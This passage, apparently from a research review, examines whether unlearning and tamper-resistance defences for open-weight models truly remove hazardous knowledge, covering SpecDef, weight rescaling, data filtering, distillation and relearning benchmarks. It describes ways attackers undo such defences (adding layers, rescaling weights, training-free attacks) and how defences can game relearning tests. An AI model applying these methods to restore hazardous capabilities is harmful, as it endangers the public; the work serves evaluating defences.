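Here σ₁(W) is the largest singular value of the chosen matrix W. The factors a and b come from the parts of the network on either side of W, and r, between 0 and 1, measures how well the directions of all three align. The bound depends on W because a change in an earlier layer passes through W before it interacts with a change in a later one. With the other factors fixed, multiplying σ₁ by α multiplies the bound by α. If the directions align poorly, r is close to zero and the bound is weak, which is one reason to enlarge many singular values in several layers.

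The effect appears even in a network whose layers are single numbers. If a layer multiplies its input x by 1, SpecDef makes it multiply by α instead and adds a layer with weight c = 1/α, so the output is still x. But if training changes c by δ, the output changes by αδx, so under a squared loss the curvature along c is α². When α = 1,000, the curvature is a million, and the step size must stay below two millionths. At a step size of one millionth, any other weight with a curvature of 1 needs about 2.3 million steps to cut its error tenfold.

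Adam has the same problem, even though its first step moves each weight by only about the learning rate. With α at a million and a learning rate of one millionth, that step changes the small network's output by as much as its original value. In a real layer, thousands of weights move at once, so a smaller α can break the model.

Rosati and colleagues suggest starting with α at the reciprocal of the smallest learning rate that still works, then adjusting α and the choice of layers with trial attacks as part of a "certification" process. A developer who did this would be tuning the defence directly against the relearning test. The test could show whether the obstruction was strong enough, but the procedure would not change how much knowledge the model contained.

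### Results with four optimizers

Even with α at a billion, SpecDef changed scores on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, by at most one point, and perplexity by 0.02. The WMDP score also stayed the same, so SpecDef doesn't suppress hazardous knowledge. For the relearning tests, Rosati and colleagues therefore applied it to a model that had already been through ELM, the concept-erasing method.

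In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, ELM alone was one of the weakest defences, failing at every learning rate. When they added SpecDef with α at 10,000, every run at all five rates diverged within about 20 steps, and accuracy stayed near its starting value of 20%. They counted a run as diverged when the model's perplexity had doubled.

The required α depended heavily on the attack. The table gives the smallest value tried at which every run diverged at every learning rate.

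| Attack | Smallest α at which every run diverged | Result at the next smaller α |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia, biology questions | 1,000 | not tested, except without SpecDef |
| Adam, biology questions | 2,500 | accuracy averaged 42.4% at the lowest rate; all runs diverged at the other four |
| AdaHessian, biology questions | 10,000 | accuracy averaged 47% at the lowest rate; all runs diverged at the other two |
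| Adam, small added set of weights, 20-billion-weight model | 10,000 | some runs reached the 60% target at two of three rates |
| Muon, biology questions | 100,000 | accuracy averaged 50% at the lowest rate; all runs diverged at the other two |
| Adam, harmful answers | 1,000,000 | some runs reached the 60% target at four of five rates |

SpecDef doesn't train against any optimizer, so all four were in effect held out, and the results can't be explained by a model that had learned to resist one in particular. The evidence for Muon is weaker than for the others because, at two of its three learning rates, it failed to bring the ELM model to 60% even without SpecDef. At the third rate, it reached 61% in 316 steps without SpecDef, so its failure there with α at 10,000 or more is some evidence of resistance.

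Too small an α made the model easier to attack. Without SpecDef, training Llama to give harmful answers took 293 steps at the lowest rate. With α at 1,000, the three runs ended after 33 steps on average, and a classifier flagged 67.4% of the answers as harmful, although at least one run diverged. On the 20-billion-weight model, the average fell from 580 steps to 16. Muon, at its highest rate, took 140 steps on the biology questions instead of 316. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients speed up training as long as the steps remain stable, and that SpecDef is meant only for values of α high enough to cause divergence.

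Even with α at 10,000, the defence did not fully stop harmful fine-tuning. At three of the learning rates, the scores are consistent with one run in three producing a very harmful model within ten steps and the other two producing almost no harmful answers. An attacker who tried a few seeds would probably have succeeded sooner than on the undefended model, which took 63 to 96 steps at those rates. The attack failed in every run only when α was a million. A developer who had set α using the biology test would have badly misjudged the model's resistance to harmful fine-tuning.

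### Counting divergence as success

These tests, like those of the earlier defences, counted divergence as a success for the defence. At the highest learning rate, training stopped after 10 steps for both the undefended Llama model, which had learned the biology questions, and the SpecDef model, which had broken down.

Rosati and colleagues take the rule from earlier work on "self-destructing" models. It is reasonable for judging a single attack, but as a measure of removal it rewards breaking down during training rather than lacking the knowledge. A model that knew no hazardous biology would have no reason to break down when someone taught it some. It would train steadily and might eventually cross the threshold, which counts as a failure.

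In the same comparison, Deep Ignorance, a model whose developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, reached 61.8% after 126 steps at the highest rate. By this scoring, it did worse than the SpecDef model, which still had whatever ELM had not removed.

The image experiments show how a broken model can look very safe. ESD, an earlier erasing method, had reduced the number of nude body parts a detector found in 205 images from 346 to 59. Retraining without further protection brought the count back to 311. With SpecDef, the count after retraining was zero. If retraining had just taught the model nothing, the count should have stayed near 59. Zero suggests that the model could no longer draw recognizable people at all, a failure that looks like a perfect result if the count is the only measure.

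A diverged run also sets the attacker back very little, because the original file is still intact. If each failed attempt ends after ten steps, fifty failures use 500 steps, slightly fewer than one full-length attack in the biology tests. An early breakdown even helps the attacker, who knows straight away to try something else. When the loss falls slowly, the attacker can use up all the available steps before knowing whether the run will work.

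Damage to a model doesn't guarantee safety either. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) followed 72 attacks on models with various defences and found that every one left the model more harmful than it was at release. In some, general ability also fell. With a defence called CTRAP, one model's harmfulness score rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while its capability score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501. With another, VAA, capability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, and harmfulness peaked at 0.363 before falling to 0.241. A tester who records only whether the model broke down would miss that the first attack left a more harmful and more capable model than the second.

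### What it costs to undo

Rosati and colleagues prove two limits on defences of this type. The first is that a developer who keeps the model's outputs the same can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. This holds if the input data are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices, such as activation functions, can't amplify signals or slopes by much. Most common architectures meet these conditions approximately, and Rosati and colleagues extend the result to them with some further technical assumptions.

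The second limit concerns the attacker's cost. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. An attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1)n layers, without changing what the model computes. The model becomes about k times as large, so the cost grows linearly with k, but the largest singular value falls to its kth root. Suppose training works again once no singular value exceeds 1,000. Then k = 2 is enough when M is a million, k = 3 when it is a billion, and k = 4 when it is a trillion. Each time the developer makes the obstruction a thousand times stronger, the attacker adds only one more multiple of the model's original size.

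Experiments on a Llama model with one defended layer were consistent with this. The attack needed one extra layer at α = 100,000, two at a million, and three at a billion. In each case, accuracy on the biology questions returned to at least 60% within 130 steps, compared with 80 steps for the same model without SpecDef. With fewer added layers, the model diverged almost at once. The attack added no biology beyond the usual training questions, so missing knowledge did not cause the earlier failures.

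Undoing SpecDef took more memory and compute when Rosati and colleagues applied it to every layer of a small model with 360 million weights. The attacker had to make the defended model about four times larger when α was 100,000, six times larger at a million, and ten times larger at ten million. The required size rises faster than in the single-layer case because moderately large singular values in many layers multiply together, so the attacker has to reduce each one further. Even so, the strongest version raised memory use only from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A single consumer graphics card could handle that, although the same multiples would be expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

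These figures apply to an attacker who knows how the defence works and has the budget to train a larger model. They are also an upper bound on the resources needed. SpecDef doesn't hide its compensating layers, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that someone who recognized them could undo the change directly. They tried some simpler approaches, including storing the weights less precisely, but these destroyed the model because SpecDef leaves it so sensitive to small errors.

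They conclude that any method that tries to maximize an attacker's training time is open to the same attack. That goes somewhat further than the proofs, which cover defences that rely on high curvature. RepNoise, for example, seems to slow training by making gradients very small, so the evidence against it is experimental.

### Aiming at chosen data

SpecDef obstructs training on any data, including harmless data, so it is a poor fit for open models, which many people download to fine-tune. This broad obstruction also shows that SpecDef is very different from removing hazardous knowledge, since a model that had lost only its knowledge of hazardous biology should still be able to learn to write legal summaries. Rosati and colleagues suggested that a later method might slow training on particular kinds of data by matching them to particular singular values.

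Rosati, Dadsetan and colleagues took up this idea later in 2026 in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. Its guarantees concern convergence, or how quickly training can reduce the loss, and they hold even when the developer has only a limited number of examples from the chosen distribution. In their paper on information removal, Rosati and colleagues describe the guarantees as holding "under specified attack assumptions", so the guarantees don't cover every attacker who might download the model.

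The same paper sets out what such assumptions have to include. An attack is defined by the weights it trains, its optimizer, its rule for choosing step sizes and the way it samples data. A guarantee for one attack defined in this way is attack-relative. A robust guarantee must hold for every attack in a stated family, including the fastest. If B is the number of steps it promises, then

B ≤ the smallest τ of any attack in the family

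If the family includes attackers who first rescale the weights without changing the outputs, the guarantee has to hold for the equivalent version of the model they can reach that relearns fastest. For a SpecDef model, these versions include the model as it was before the defence. A guarantee against an attacker who can restore that version can't exceed the number of steps ELM alone provided, which was 20 at the highest learning rate.

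Rescaling can greatly speed up an attacker's retraining. Rosati and colleagues trained a small BERT language model to lose a task and then retrained it. Recovery took 280 steps in one run, but only 25 after a function-preserving rescaling, with the same batches of data and the same choice of learning rates. This was a single pair of runs, but the two models started with identical outputs and internal representations, so a difference in stored information can't explain the gap.

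A defence that targets chosen data also assumes something about what the attacker will train on. Qi and colleagues had already successfully attacked RepNoise and TAR using only harmless data. A developer can't simply slow training on harmless data too, because ordinary users need to train on it. Zheng and colleagues found a related limit in their linear setting when the harmful and harmless data vary along the same directions.

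### Why several optimizers can fail together

Held-out optimizers are still worth adding to a relearning test. AdaHessian, for example, quickly broke RepNoise at a learning rate where Adam had failed. But four failed attacks are strong evidence of the behaviour's removal only if the optimizers would fail for different reasons.

Suppose each of four optimizers has a 20% chance of missing knowledge that a model has kept. If their failures are independent, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. If one property of the weights makes them all fail together, all four miss it 20% of the time, and the last three tests add nothing. SpecDef comes close to the second case once α is large enough.

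Despite their differences, none of the four optimizers fully accounts for the curvature SpecDef creates. Adam and Muon control the size of an update but don't adjust for how strongly the next layer amplifies or shrinks the change, so an update of normal size can be far too large for a SpecDef model. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate curvature, but only for each weight separately, while SpecDef's curvature also comes from interactions between weights in different layers. Rosati and colleagues attribute the failure of such methods to errors in these estimates and to the curvature changing as the weights move.

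A held-out optimizer would be more useful if its progress didn't depend on how the weights are scaled. The exact natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the model's predictions, has this property. Rosati and colleagues leave open how well such attacks would work. Calculating the exact natural gradient for a large language model is impractical, so any usable version would again be an approximation, and it could fail on a model like this for the same reasons as Sophia and AdaHessian.

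## How quickly does a model relearn what it was never taught?

A model that never trained on the forget set can still learn it quickly if the rest of its training has prepared it well. In published proofs and experiments, this takes anywhere from one step to more than a thousand, so a hitting time means little by itself. To interpret it, a tester needs a reference model trained without the forget set. If the unlearned model relearns faster than the reference model under the same attack, it has probably kept some of what it was meant to forget. If it relearns more slowly, something besides removal must be slowing it down.

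### Same outputs, different relearning speeds

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained small language models from scratch, which let them build proper reference models. In their language experiment, the original model had 100 million weights and learned from 2 billion tokens (words and word fragments), half English and half Korean. Korean was the forget set, so the reference model had the same design but saw only the English half. A second experiment used models with 300 million weights. Its forget set was multiplication and division, so the reference model learned addition and subtraction from the same kind of exercises.

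The researchers tested whether a model that behaves exactly like the reference model would also relearn like it. They trained the original model to imitate the reference model's outputs on both the retain set and the forget set, until the two models gave almost the same probabilities. No practical unlearning method could expect to match the reference model more closely, since a developer who already had the reference model could simply release it. They also trained a randomly initialized model, the student, in the same way.

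Lee and colleagues then retrained all three models on the forget set for 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates, the largest a thousand times the smallest, and took the attacker's best result at each point. The original model relearned much faster than the reference model at every learning rate. The student relearned at about the same speed as the reference model.

Before the attack, the three models' outputs were practically the same, but only the original model had ever learned Korean or multiplication. Its faster relearning must have come from something left in its weights. Nobody had trained these models to relearn slowly, and under that condition relearning speed was a correct indicator of which one had kept the knowledge.

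### Distillation without a reference model

Lee and colleagues next tried distillation without a reference model, training new models to copy ones that had only undergone ordinary unlearning. One unlearning method, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible continuations of forget-set text. It lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. They then trained a randomly initialized student on the unlearned model's outputs for as many steps as the original training had taken.

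The students relearned much more slowly than the models they had copied, and some relearned almost as slowly as the reference model. The improvement was smaller when the copied model was poor. The RMU model, for example, had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division but only 62% on addition and subtraction, and its student relearned faster than the others.

Apart from the relearning results, there is a good reason to think that distillation removes knowledge. The student receives only the outputs of the model it copies. If those outputs contain no information about Korean, the student can't learn Korean from them, even if the original model's weights still hold some. This fits what Kodama and colleagues found for distillation in their small logic networks.

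Its main drawback is cost, because the student has to learn everything else again. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a cheaper version called UNDO, which starts from partly damaged weights:

θ_start = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights like those of a new network, α sets how much of the unlearned model to replace, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α and β are both 1, the student starts with entirely random weights. Distillation then repairs the damage. In most runs, it continues until the student regains 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the retain set.

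They scored the result as

(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_reference − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forget set after the relearning attack. A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and a score of 1 means that the model resisted as well as the reference model. More damage gave higher scores but took more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the reference model with 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train one. Tran and Woo also mix noise into the weights, but they do it to make the relearning delay as long as possible. On Lee and colleagues' scale, a score well above 1 would be a reason for suspicion.

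UNDO was less successful on Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens. The researchers could use only 300 million tokens to repair it, or 0.015% as many, so they had to damage it less. Even then, its MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%. With as much damage as in the smaller experiments, its accuracy stayed at 25% after repair, no better than guessing. UNDO slowed relearning of the WMDP material, but other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. There was no Gemma model trained without hazardous biology for comparison, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the slower relearning came from removing that knowledge.

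### Filtering hazardous biology before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) produced the closest thing to a reference model for hazardous biology. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model saw unfiltered data. For the others, the researchers compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker filter used a classifier to keep some harmless documents in the final phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not noticeably lower performance on general benchmarks.

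The researchers then retrained the models on those hazardous-biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They ran four attacks on each model, two that changed all the weights and two that trained a small set of added weights. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activations when the topic is hazardous. The filtered models' scores rose during the attacks but stayed well below the unfiltered model's. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with defences added after training.

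They also retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Siddiqui and colleagues had found the same contrast in image classifiers.

It was hard to measure what the filtered models had learned, because a model can get WMDP-Bio questions right without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them. Filtered models scored at chance on this second version before retraining.

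O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the defence by training filtered models on deliberately false biology, which they expected to make the correct facts harder to learn. Instead, the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess. A reference model can therefore improve in a relearning test without learning the hazardous facts, so a tester should not count an equal improvement in an unlearned model as evidence of retained knowledge.

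Casper went further than the evidence when he said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the SpecDef comparison, a filtered model passed the 60% threshold after a short attack with benchmark questions. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models did well on hazardous-biology questions when they could read a passage containing the answer, so these models have the general skills to use the knowledge and lack only the facts.

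O'Brien and colleagues are more cautious. They note that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred can run thousands more at little extra cost. Good data may be harder to get, since WMDP's developers spent over $200,000 making their datasets and tests. O'Brien and colleagues also think other attacks would probably recover more than theirs did.

### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to protect much less against unwanted behaviour than against hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. They suggest that knowledge of hazardous biology depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents, while a model can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without such facts.

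If this is right, a reference model that was never taught a harmful behaviour would learn it quickly. A defence that delayed harmful answers for thousands of steps would therefore not be returning the model to its state before it learned the behaviour. The delay might still be useful to a developer, but it would be poor evidence that the behaviour had been removed.

### Reversing the ranking by rescaling

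Rosati and colleagues used the same filtered and unfiltered models in their October 2026 work on information removal. They used function-preserving rescaling to make the unfiltered model learn more slowly, and they rescaled the model with the strong filter so that it learned faster. All the attacks used plain gradient descent for 293 updates on 1,173 benchmark questions, with another 100 questions held out. The table gives the median number of updates and the mean accuracy over three seeds.

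| Model | Updates to 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rescaled filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the training questions, and rescaling closed a little over half of the gap on the held-out questions. The remaining six points could be partly chance, since the held-out set had only 100 questions and the standard deviations across seeds were two to five points.

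Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported for the filtered models is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the scale in which the weights are written. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It used a single short attack on benchmark questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on documents for up to 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues also tried only one rescaling of each model and never tried to speed up relearning in the unfiltered one. An attacker could rescale either model, so a fair comparison would use the version of each that relearns fastest. The filtered model might still be slower in that comparison.

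The last row of the table is a more serious problem for relearning tests. Nobody had removed anything from the unfiltered model, yet it took longer than the filtered model to reach 60% and ended with a slightly lower held-out score. A tester who used only this attack, with the filtered model as the reference, would have found no sign that the unfiltered model still knew biology. Relearning as slowly as a reference model under one attack therefore doesn't establish that a model's knowledge was removed.

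### Zero information and one-step recovery

A developer might hope that removing all the relevant information would at least guarantee slow relearning. Rosati and colleagues disprove this with a very small example. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer Y is X itself. The model outputs

Z = aX

and the developer releases it with a = 0. The output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer, and I(Y; Z) = 0. The weight can also be independent of any harmful training data, because the developer may have filtered all of it out and left a at its starting value.

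Since X² is always 1, the attacker's loss is

L(a) = ½(a − 1)²

At a = 0 the gradient is −1, so one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 moves a to 1 and the loss to zero. The calculation is the same as in the earlier one-weight model with s = 1, but X is now the input itself. The model can therefore recover in one step without having kept a learned signal, because the task is easy to learn from the input.

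This puts a ceiling on what information alone can certify. Suppose a certificate promises that any model with information I will resist for at least B(I) steps. The promise has to hold for every such model, including this one, so

B(0) ≤ 1

for any family of attacks that includes this gradient step. A model that starts above the loss threshold always needs at least one step, so the certificate promises nothing.

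A model with zero information about the answer can also be impossible to train by gradient descent. Suppose the output is abX, where a and b are both trainable. If the developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, one gradient step again recovers everything, so the hitting time is 1. If a and b are both zero, both gradients are zero too, so gradient descent never changes the weights and the model never recovers. Yet the two models give the same outputs and contain equally little information about the answer. The second offers no real protection either, since almost any small random change to its weights would let training begin.

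Rosati and colleagues also tried this idea on a language model with 160 million weights. They froze the model and added a small classifier to sort news stories into four topics. They then set one matrix in the classifier to zero, which made its output the same for every story, and the attack trained only that matrix. When the layer before that matrix was at full scale, the median recovery took one step. At a fiftieth of that scale it took 306 steps, and at smaller scales the classifier did not recover within 500. They show that a larger step size would restore the fast recovery at every scale except zero.

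This experiment is a weaker example of absence than the proof. The researchers had already trained the surrounding layers on the same news task, so those layers still held much of what the classifier needed. This is a case of suppression, because the weights contained information about the topics even though the output did not.

Rosati and colleagues criticize the filtering results but consider filtering and unlearning useful. Both can slow an attack, for instance by raising the loss at which it starts. The proof shows only that a guarantee also needs assumptions about how the attacker trains.

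### When an unlearned model is slower than its reference

One possible case is BERT-Tiny, the small model that Rosati and colleagues had also used to test rescaling. They trained it to sort news stories into four topics, then scrubbed two of the topics by pushing its internal representations of stories on those topics towards its representations of stories on the other two. Accuracy on the scrubbed topics fell from 91.7% to 53.4%. Relearning them took an average of 252 updates (standard deviation 67), compared with 75 (standard deviation 5) for a copy that had never trained on the news task.

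If the scrub had only removed knowledge, we would expect the scrubbed model to learn about as quickly as one that never had the knowledge. It took more than three times as long, which is a warning sign. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the scrubbed model had learned the two retained topics and the copy had not. They scored 96.3% and 34.1% on those topics, respectively. The scrubbed model may have been slower partly because it had to stop assigning every story to a retained topic. A model that had learned only the two retained topics would have been a better reference, but the researchers did not train one.

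They did test a randomly initialized BERT-Tiny, which failed to learn the topics within 1,000 updates. The scrubbed model relearned them at least four times faster than that, which would suggest it had kept a great deal. So 252 updates can look too slow or too fast depending on the reference model. The pretrained copy is the more sensible reference because the scrub was never meant to remove the model's general knowledge of English.

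The image generators in *UNO* also relearned faster than their reference models in some cases and more slowly in others. The researchers made one model forget the handwritten digit 1 and another forget male faces. They then retrained each on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps, did the same with a reference model trained only on the retain set, and counted how many of 128 generated images showed the forgotten class. The table gives the increase in that count divided by the reference model's increase.

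| Unlearning method | Handwritten digits | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.270 | 1.357 |
| UNO-S (a faster variant) | 0.288 | 1.529 |
| Gradient surgery | 0.288 | 1.329 |
| An earlier feature-unlearning method | 0.261 | 1.443 |
| Reference model | 1 | 1 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little. The published ratios for digits fit an increase of 111 images for the reference model and between 29 and 32 for the others, so the methods differ from each other by at most three images but from the reference model by much more. All the face models recovered more than their reference, which suggests they had kept information about male faces.

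The researchers took the slow recovery of the digit as a sign of successful unlearning, although removal alone can't explain a ratio below 0.3. UNO's distinctive term pushes the retain-set and forget-set gradients towards right angles, but it can't be the whole cause of the extra resistance, because the two methods without it produced just as much. Gradient ascent, which is not in the table, would have ranked first on slow relearning alone, with a ratio of exactly zero on the digits, but it had damaged the model so badly that its images were unrecognizable.

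Adding a defence to a filtered model can reveal a similar excess. O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models and found that it might slightly increase resistance to retraining. Since those models had little hazardous biology knowledge to remove, most of any extra resistance would have to come from something other than removing knowledge. With circuit breaking added, the models also stopped answering hazardous-biology questions when the prompt contained the answer, an ability that filtering alone leaves intact.

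### Matching the reference model

These results suggest a different target for developers. An unlearned model should relearn about as quickly as a good reference model, and both faster and slower relearning should count against it. One way to express this is to minimize

M(θ) = Σₐ [log τₐ(θ) − log τₐ(θ_ref)]²

where the sum runs over different attacks a, τₐ is the hitting time under each attack, and θ_ref stands for the reference model's weights. A developer who maximizes delay would prefer BERT-Tiny's 252 updates to its 75. With the pretrained copy as the reference, M would favour 75. Hitting times also vary between seeds, so a match means falling within the spread of the reference model's own runs.

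The comparison works only if the attacks are strong enough for the reference model to recover. If neither model recovers within the budget, the tester can't tell whether they match. A developer could also produce a match by suppressing the knowledge and adding the right amount of obstruction, and the slowed unfiltered model came close to matching this way. Using several attacks makes this harder, because the obstruction has to slow each of them by the right amount.

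The reference model can also be a poor baseline. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little, so their models probably missed some harmless biology. A reference model that lacks this background may relearn too slowly, and some obstruction could then be mistaken for removal.

Few developers of large models can afford to train a second one just for comparison. But O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, and suggest using them to study unlearning. Researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and check whether it relearns like the filtered one.

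## Which further criteria expose obstruction?

Few large models have a reference model, and a developer can fake a match with one, so testers need other measurements, ideally ones where obstruction cannot improve a model's score. Each of the main candidates exposes some kinds of obstruction and misses others, and researchers have already begun to train models to do well on several of them.

### Learning an unrelated task

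SpecDef disrupts training on every subject, which removing one kind of knowledge would not do. A tester can check for this by fine-tuning the modified and original models on harmless material and comparing how quickly they learn. If the modified model is also slower to learn harmless subjects, its weights are obstructing training in general.

The TAR model did better, gaining 7.5 points on economics questions after Tamirisa and colleagues retrained it on economics text, but they used smaller steps than in most of their biology attacks. A gentler start also overcomes most of TAR's resistance to relearning biology, so the economics run may simply have avoided the obstruction. The harmless run is informative only if it uses the same optimizer, step sizes and budget as the relearning attack.

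Obstruction aimed at chosen data is harder to expose. In the one-weight model, shrinking the factor s to 0.1 delayed recovery from 22 steps to 2,302. If the model had a second weight, with a factor of 1, for some other task, that task would still take 22 steps. A model that had really lost the first task could show the same pattern, so checking the speed of learning on another task cannot distinguish targeted obstruction from real loss.

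A 2025 defence called SEAM works in this selective way. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe it, training lowers the quantity

cos(g_harm, g_ordinary)

where g_harm is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_ordinary is the gradient on ordinary text. The two gradients then point in opposing directions. An attack step of size η changes the loss on ordinary text by about −η(g_harm · g_ordinary), which is positive when the gradients oppose each other, so harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general ability. A step on ordinary text still lowers the ordinary loss as usual, and it even raises the harmful loss slightly. A test of unrelated learning should therefore find nothing wrong. The obstruction turned out to be weak in Kuo and colleagues' experiments, where SEAM reduced the success rate of harmful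 fine-tuning only from 76.6% to 73.4%.

A developer who knows which harmless tasks the tester will use can also train for those. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this by lowering the condition number on a harmless task and raising it on a harmful one. Tasks close to the forget set are harder to protect, since obstruction aimed at hazardous biology may spill over into ordinary microbiology. But real removal can also erase background knowledge that helps with neighbouring subjects, so slow learning there does not prove obstruction.

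### Bringing the behaviour out without training

Obstructing training cannot slow an attack that involves no training. Kuo and colleagues used such attacks on models built to resist fine-tuning. The share of harmful answers, which had been below 10% in all but one case, rose to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also reports substantial increases from training-free attacks on three open models. It recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

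A successful attack that doesn't retrain the model is stronger evidence of obstruction than fast relearning, because whatever it extracts was almost certainly in the model already. Kuo and colleagues argue that defences against fine-tuning assume an attacker must teach the model harmful behaviour, although the model has already learned a good deal of it in pretraining.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence. The later TAR biology model, for example, withstood every change of question format but not retraining on harmless text. Siddiqui and colleagues found a similar gap in their image classifiers, which recovered the forgotten pictures after retraining on the retain set but not after quantization. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, had previously revived unlearned knowledge in language models. In the classifiers, forget-set accuracy did not change until precision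 was so low that the whole model collapsed. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes each weight of a very large model so little that rounding can undo the change, which would explain why small models behave differently.

Damaged models can also do well on these tests. In Kuo and colleagues' comparison, the TAR model gave fewer harmful answers under attack than the SEAM model but scored only 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model. Testers therefore need to measure the quality of the answers as well as their harmfulness.

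### Starting from the same accuracy

Many papers summarize a relearning test by the gain, accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that gains are hard to compare when models start from different scores.

A model's internal activations vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along most others. They found that ordinary unlearning mainly changes the high-variance directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. So their own method, minor component unlearning (MCU), concentrates on the low-variance directions. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, which retrains the model on some facts and tests it on others. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on WMDP's questions about cyberattacks, where guessing scores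 25%.

| Comparison | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results, without MCU | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Main results, with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Equal start, without MCU | 23.6% | 38.9% | 15.3 |
| Equal start, with MCU | 23.9% | 32.6% | 8.7 |

In the main results, MCU reduces the gain by 11.3 points. About half comes from a higher score before the attack, and only 5.6 points come from a lower score after it. The lower score matters more because an attacker cares how much the model knows after the attack, not how much it improved.

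Judged by gain, a model can even rank above one that reveals less after the attack. On questions about historical dates, one model with MCU went from 31.7% to 33.7%, and another, which used a different base method, went from 25.9% to 30.9%. The first gained less but revealed more after the attack. The TAR model without an initial safeguard is an extreme case, since on average it gained nothing from retraining but had started at 47.3%.

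To make a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues saved a copy of each model after every epoch of unlearning and attacked each copy separately. They then compared copies that had nearly the same accuracy before the attack and a similar loss on ordinary text. MCU kept its advantage: its accuracy after the attack was 6.3 points lower on the cyberattack questions and 4.2 points lower on the biology questions. These results come from a fifth of the questions, only about 41 for cyberattacks and 29 for biology, so the biology result in particular could be partly chance. MCU also needed 208 unlearning steps to reach the matched accuracy on cyberattacks, while the other method needed 96.

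A starting score of 20.2% is suspicious in itself. Xiao and colleagues score a model by the average probability it gives to the correct answer, and a model that knew nothing should average about 25%. A lower score may mean the model was avoiding correct answers, which it could do only if it still had some information about them.

Matching the starting accuracy removes a misleading piece of arithmetic, but it does not detect obstruction, since the one-weight models also started from identical outputs. MCU may itself owe part of its success to obstruction. In Xiao and colleagues' simplified theory, the share of a change that T steps of relearning reverse along direction k is

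Rₖ ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²T)

where σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, reversing the same share of the change takes a hundred times as many steps. Unlearning along low-variance directions would therefore be slow to undo even if it took away no more information. Xiao and colleagues describe CIR, an earlier method that they combined with MCU in all of these experiments, in similar terms, saying that it puts forgetting in places "that relearning reverses slowly under a limited budget".

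They also argue that low-variance directions hold details specific to single examples, which an attacker could not rebuild from related data no matter how long the training lasted. If that is right, MCU also removes some information, but the accuracies fit both explanations.

A developer could game a matched comparison by picking a favourable pair of copies, or by suppressing the knowledge just enough to reach the agreed starting score. Plotting every saved copy's accuracy after the attack against its accuracy before the attack would make this harder.

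### Distance and barriers in weight space

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for signs of incomplete unlearning in the weights themselves. One was the distance between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_U. Another was linear mode connectivity, which they tested by mixing the two sets of weights:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ_U

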